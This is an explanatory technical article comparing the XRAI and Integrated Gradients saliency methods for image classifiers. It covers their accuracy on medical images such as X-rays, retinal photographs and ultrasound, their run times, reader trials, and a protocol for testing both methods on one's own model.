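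XRAI could get a good localization score on X-rays just by ranking the right anatomical region first. Suppose a lesion covers 5% of an X-ray and lies inside a lung that covers 15%. If XRAI ranked that whole lung first, its area under the precision-recall curve would be about 0.33. If it ranked both lungs first, covering 30% of the image, the area would be about 0.17. A random ranking would give about 0.05. Researchers could test how much of XRAI's success comes from finding the right anatomy by measuring how closely the best-fitting segment in each X-ray matches the lesion. If the best segments fit poorly, XRAI is mostly finding the right part of the chest.

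A saliency map can also overlap a lesion well without showing what the classifier relied on. The trials measured localization, stability and dependence on the model's weights, but not whether hiding XRAI's top-ranked regions changed the prediction. Google Cloud could therefore be right that XRAI explains X-ray classifiers badly, even though it locates lesions well. For a user who only wants the location, the trials are much better evidence than Google Cloud's guidance.

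*Development and validation of a deep learning model*, which describes a network that detects signs of tuberculosis, shows XRAI and Grad-CAM maps for ten chest X-rays, five of them false positives. The two methods generally highlighted similar regions but sometimes differed in how much they highlighted and how strongly. XRAI therefore doesn't obviously fail on X-rays, although both maps could be wrong even where they agree.

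Images that are mostly empty may be harder to explain. In *A benchmark analysis of saliency-based explainable deep learning methods*, Atemkeng, Chuma and colleagues (2025) applied saliency methods to a classifier that distinguishes two types of radio galaxy, one brightest near the centre and the other at its outer edges. Grad-CAM and two of its relatives highlighted these bright areas. Most of the other methods, including XRAI and several versions of IG, tended to mark entire columns of pixels. The comparison was by eye, on three images of each type, and a map that copied the image's brightness would have done well. It shows which maps looked sensible to astronomers, but is weak evidence about which maps described the network.

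### Small, thin and irregular targets

The size and shape of the target matter as much as the type of image. A 2022 study by Adriel Saporta, Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and others tested seven saliency methods, including IG and Grad-CAM but not XRAI, on ten conditions that doctors commonly diagnose from chest X-rays. The methods consistently did worse than radiologists, according to Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*.

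Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others drew outlines for the human benchmark. Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 was generally the best combination of method and network, but its average overlap with the reference was 24% lower than the benchmark radiologists'. For lung lesions it was 76% lower. The researchers then related the overlap (IoU, from 0 to 1) to each abnormality's geometry:

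| Change in the abnormality | Change in Grad-CAM's overlap |
|---|---|
| From smallest to largest | +0.57 |
| From least to most elongated | −0.43 |
| From most to least rectangular | −0.26 |

The researchers suspect that Grad-CAM's coarse grid is responsible, so these numbers don't apply directly to IG or XRAI. IG has fine enough resolution for small targets, but its dots overlap poorly with a solid outline. Before measuring overlap, the researchers smoothed the IG maps over squares 50 or 100 pixels wide, which made IG close to an area-based method.

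In *Systematic Comparison of Heatmapping Techniques in Deep Learning* (2020), Van Craenendonck, Elen and colleagues tested ten methods, including IG but not XRAI, on retinal photographs in which experts had marked four types of lesion. They divided each photograph into a 10 by 10 grid and measured how many of the 15 squares with the most lesion were also among the 15 with the most attribution. Grad-CAM on VGG-16 scored highest overall, at 0.51. For microaneurysms, tiny bulges in blood vessels that made up only 1% of the marked pixels, guided backpropagation on ResNet-50 scored highest, at 0.42.

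The result for microaneurysms suggests that fine-grained maps help with the smallest targets, even when the test is coarse. But guided backpropagation's maps hardly changed in Adebayo and colleagues' randomization test, so the method may highlight small dots because they have sharp edges, regardless of what the network has learned.

XRAI's settings make it poorly suited to thin targets such as cracks. It drops segments of fewer than 20 pixels and widens the rest. A crack 2 pixels wide and 100 long covers 200 pixels, but its widened segment covers about 1,300. If the surrounding pixels have attributions near zero, the segment's average attribution is only about 15% of the crack's. Reducing the widening or using a pixel-level map is better for these targets.

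A method can also form regions from the attributions instead of the colours. *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* describes a screening system that computes IG in 20 steps, groups nearby highlighted pixels with a clustering algorithm, and draws a circle around each group. A cluster needs only 4 points, so a lesion too small for an XRAI segment can still get a circle. The user gets a few places to look at, and the lesions do not need clear borders. However, noise in the IG map could produce circles where there is no lesion.

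### Texture and opposing evidence

XRAI can suit textures because the evidence in a texture is spread over an area and no single pixel matters much. In a leopard photograph shown by Kapishnikov and colleagues, XRAI first selects the face, which was enough for a correct classification, and then the body.

However, a texture can produce attributions that cancel. Suppose spots cover 40% of a leopard's coat and have an attribution of 0.02 per pixel, while the fur between them has −0.01. The average over the coat is 0.002, a tenth of the value on a spot. XRAI might rank the coat low even though the network relies on its pattern, but an IG map would show the alternating signs. Smaller segments could separate the spots from the fur, though widening those segments would mix the two again.

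The same problem arises when a black cat leans against a black dog and both fall in one segment. One remedy is to average the positive and negative attributions separately:

$$P_s = \frac{1}{|s|}\sum_{i \in s} \max(A_i, 0), \qquad N_s = \frac{1}{|s|}\sum_{i \in s} \max(-A_i, 0)$$

XRAI's usual average over the whole segment is $P_s - N_s$. If both $P_s$ and $N_s$ are large, the segment may contain opposing evidence or only noise, since zero-mean normal errors with standard deviation $\sigma$ make each about $0.4\sigma$. Comparing the segment with a patch of plain background helps to distinguish the two.

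### Numbers, words and tables

A regression model predicts a quantity instead of a class. In *Probing an AI regression model for hand bone age determination*, Wang (2021) examined a network that estimates a child's skeletal age from a hand X-ray. Wang argues that such a model probably uses most of the image, so a map designed to locate one object is unsatisfactory. He raised the brightness of each pixel by one level, ran the network again, and averaged the absolute changes in predicted age over five regions of the hand.

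A patch of muscle near the thumb had the highest average gradient, at 0.0092 months per brightness level, compared with 0.0061 for the wrist. The muscle contains no information about bone age, and Wang suggests that the network is vulnerable there, so noise or an unexpected structure could cause an error. However, the wrist's total gradient was nearly five times the muscle's because the wrist region is about seven times as large. The study used one network and measured plain gradients, not IG or XRAI.

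XRAI ranks segments from the highest average attribution down, which suits a class score but not always a quantity, such as age predicted from an image of a child's hand. If the network predicts 100 months for the baseline and 60 for the hand, the attributions sum to −40. The regions that make the hand look young have negative attributions, so XRAI ranks them last. The user has to reverse the signs or rank by absolute value.

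The white baseline could also lead XRAI to give large attributions to an empty background. Wang's program set everything outside the hand to black, so the network never learned how to treat brightness there, and the gradients were several times as large as those inside the hand. IG with a black baseline gives these background pixels zero attribution, but with a white baseline they change from white to black, so the large gradients affect their attributions. Restricting the segments to the hand would keep the background out of the ranking.

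Segments are hard to define for text and tables. XRAI groups features by similarity, but the natural groups in text are words, phrases and sentences, which depend more on grammar. In a table, a natural group might be all the columns that describe a person's income. XRAI's other steps don't transfer well either. Widening a phrase by five words would often take in the rest of the sentence, and averaging would lower the score of a long phrase that contains words like "the". Adding up IG attributions over groups that the user chooses is simpler.

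### Regions from anatomy

Medical images often have natural groups too. In *LAYER*, Zeng, Perti and colleagues (2025) studied a network that predicts muscle-related lower back pain from three-dimensional ultrasound. They collected more than 4,000 scans from 113 people, 72 of whom had chronic back pain. Some scans were ordinary ultrasound, which shows structure, and others were shear-wave imaging, which measures stiffness.

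A separate network first divides each scan into six tissue layers, from the skin down through fat and fascia (sheets of connective tissue) to the muscle. LAYER then blanks out one layer at a time and runs the classifier again. If $C(I)$ is the predicted probability of pain for scan $I$ and $M_i$ is the mask of layer $i$, the layer's score is

$$SS_i = \big|\,\mathrm{logit}(C(I)) - \mathrm{logit}(C(I \odot (1 - M_i)))\,\big|,$$

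where the logit turns a probability into log-odds and $\odot$ multiplies the scan by the mask. LAYER is therefore an occlusion method with anatomical regions, and it adds up no gradients.

On ordinary ultrasound, the deep fascia scored highest at 0.420, ahead of muscle at 0.279. After Zeng and colleagues divided the scores by volume, skin ranked first and muscle last. XRAI also divides by area, so it would favour thin layers too.

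Zeng and colleagues compared LAYER with IG, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad by ranking the six layers with each method, then adding or removing the layers in that order. LAYER scored 1.384 for insertion and 0.839 for deletion, significantly outperforming the other three methods on both (p < 0.05). The deletion result is partly circular, because LAYER's top-ranked layer is the one whose removal changes the output most, and the test removes that layer first. The insertion result is stronger evidence, because the insertion test starts from an empty scan, which LAYER doesn't use.

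Direct occlusion is practical when there are only six regions, because occluding each one takes six extra runs of the network and occluding every pair of layers takes 15 more. Occluding pairs also reveals interactions that a single ranking can't. On shear-wave scans, removing the deep fascia and the muscle together had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, while the skin and the fat beneath it were partly redundant. LAYER's advantage over IG doesn't show that IG would do worse with ordinary photographs, or that XRAI would do better on ultrasound, since Zeng and colleagues didn't test XRAI.

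Anatomical regions also make it possible to summarize many images. Google Cloud warns that one attribution may not reflect a model's overall behaviour and advises users to aggregate over a dataset. Averaging pixel maps makes little sense when objects appear in different places in each photograph, and XRAI draws new segments for every image. Every back has the same six layers, so attributions can be aggregated by layer. The main weakness is the network that finds the layers, because a misplaced boundary assigns evidence to the wrong tissue.

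A program could also average IG over anatomical regions instead of XRAI's segments. *An Explainable Web-Based Diagnostic System for Alzheimer's Disease* says that XRAI's regions in brain scans match anatomical structures. They may match where structures differ in brightness, but Kapishnikov and colleagues say that the algorithm does not explicitly choose segments that align with human perception. If anatomy matters to the user, a brain atlas is a safer source of boundaries.

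### How long each method takes

Integrated gradients and XRAI both compute one gradient per step for each baseline, so with the same baselines and number of steps, this part takes the same amount of computation. XRAI then needs more computation to segment the image and select the segments one by one. Google Cloud suggests starting XRAI at 50 steps, which means 100 gradients with two baselines, and sets a limit of 100 steps.

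Tursun and colleagues measured average times for 5,000 ImageNet photographs on an NVIDIA T4, a graphics processor for data centres:

| Method | Seconds per image |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.03 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.04 |
| Score-CAM | 2.47 |
| RISE | 38.25 |
| XRAI | 42.17 |

Hartley and colleagues report a similar time for XRAI, 31 seconds. IG took about a second per image in Salek and Enguehard's test, but a search found no paper that timed IG and XRAI on the same computer. *From Classification to Segmentation with Explainable AI* (2023) compared several methods on images of cracks and found IG the slowest. The fastest, gradient times input, took 0.251 seconds.

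Guided backpropagation needs one forward and one backward pass and takes 0.04 seconds, so it can be used to estimate roughly how XRAI's time is divided. At that rate, 100 pairs of passes would take 4 of XRAI's roughly 42 seconds, leaving about 38 for segmentation and selection. Even 200 pairs would take only 8 seconds. Simplifying the segmentation or selection would therefore save more time than using fewer steps, which would save little.

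XRAI's 42 seconds per image may be acceptable for a single diagnosis. Processing 50,000 photographs on one such processor would take more than 24 days with XRAI and 25 minutes with Grad-CAM.

### What readers do with a map

In a 2019 trial by Sayres, Taly and colleagues, *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading*, ten ophthalmologists graded 1,796 retinal photographs for diabetic retinopathy. They worked without help, with the network's predicted grades, or with both the grades and an IG heatmap. The table shows how well they recognized moderate or worse disease.

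| Help | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 96.6% |
| Grades | 87.5% | 96.1% |
| Grades and heatmap | 88.7% | 95.5% |

Most of the gain in sensitivity came from the grades. Grades with heatmaps made readers more accurate for patients with retinopathy (p < 0.001) but less accurate for patients without it (p = 0.006). Sayres and colleagues conclude that, for most cases, showing grades with heatmaps was only as effective as showing the grades alone.

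*Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading* (Taly, Joseph and colleagues, 2019), an earlier abstract of the project, covers nine readers and reports more favourable results for diseased eyes. Readers chose the correct one of five grades 47.5% of the time without help, 56.9% with the network's grades, and 61.5% with its grades and a map. The network alone was correct 57.5% of the time. The maps helped most when the network was uncertain about an eye with some disease, when the image was poor, or when advanced disease had signs that readers often missed, such as scars from laser treatment.

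IG heatmaps probably make doctors' readings of healthy eyes less accurate because IG attributes the network's score to pixels even when there is no lesion. If the display rescales the map so that its highest values look bright, a healthy retina will have bright spots too, and a doctor may take them for signs of disease. The screening system that draws circles shows them only for positive predictions. This avoids the problem for healthy patients whom the network classifies correctly, but false positives still get circles.

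Maps also add 10 to 30 seconds per image, according to Nale's (2018) report on a conference presentation of the study. Sayres and colleagues found that grading became faster during the experiment, especially with heatmaps, so practice may remove some of the added time.

The trial had no XRAI condition, and a search found no study that gave the same readers both IG and XRAI maps. XRAI's maps are probably easier to read, but they might also make a wrong prediction more convincing, because a solid region looks more definite than scattered dots. A new trial could show readers the same predictions with an IG map, an XRAI map, no map, or a map from another patient. Including the other patient's map would help separate the effect of a map's content from the effect of having any map to look at.

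### Testing both methods on your own model

Results vary so much with the network and the images that testing the methods on the model in question is better than relying on published rankings. For microscope images of tissue, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) similarly advises comparing methods on the same model and checking that their results hold across hospitals. It also notes that many researchers use IG as a reference for faithfulness, which is risky if IG is one of the methods being tested.

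A useful test needs perhaps 200 images like those the model will meet, with small and large targets in separate groups. The user should fix the baselines in advance and give both methods the same ones, so that a difference between the maps doesn't come from the baseline. At 42 seconds per image, one set of XRAI maps takes about two hours and twenty minutes. The test has three parts:

1. Randomize the weights. Replace the trained weights with random ones, compute new IG attributions, and score the same segments again. Do this for several random networks and compare the order of the segments before and after. For IG, compare the order of the pixels.
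2. Test the segments without the attributions. Keep XRAI's segments but give each one a single random score. Repeat this about 20 times, then once more with the average output of an edge detector in each segment.
3. Delete the top-ranked areas. Hide the top 5%, 10% and 20% of the image according to IG, XRAI, the controls from part 2 and a random choice of pixels. Run the network each time and record the fall in the class score. Use at least two fillings, such as a blur and the average colour.

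In the first part, the order of the scores matters more than their size. Zeng and colleagues report that LAYER's average score fell from 0.125 to 0.0000845 after they randomized the weights. The random network therefore hardly reacted to missing layers, but it could still have ranked them in the same order. The user should also look at the absolute value of each correlation, because a random network may rank segments by brightness in either direction, and the positive and negative correlations would then average to zero. With 50 segments, unrelated rankings have an average absolute correlation of about 0.11. A much higher value means the image or the architecture, not the training, determines a large part of the map.

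The deletion test hides patches when it uses an XRAI map and dots when it uses an IG map, and this difference alone can decide the result. A second run is therefore useful, with the image divided into a grid of, say, 14 by 14 squares and each square scored by the average of the map inside it. The test then hides the same shapes for every method. The grid removes fine detail, so the original test is still necessary for small targets.

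If XRAI does no better than the same segments with random scores, its ranking gives little information about the network. If it clearly beats the random and edge-based scores but only ties with IG on the grid, the attributions are informative, and the choice between the two methods can depend on readability and time.

Comparing the methods image by image makes the test more precise. If the difference in score between two methods has a standard deviation of 0.2 across images, the average difference over 200 images has a standard error of 0.014, so a gap of less than about 0.03 could be chance. If neither method beats a random choice by more than that, the user will learn more from covering a few regions by hand and rerunning the network than from either map.
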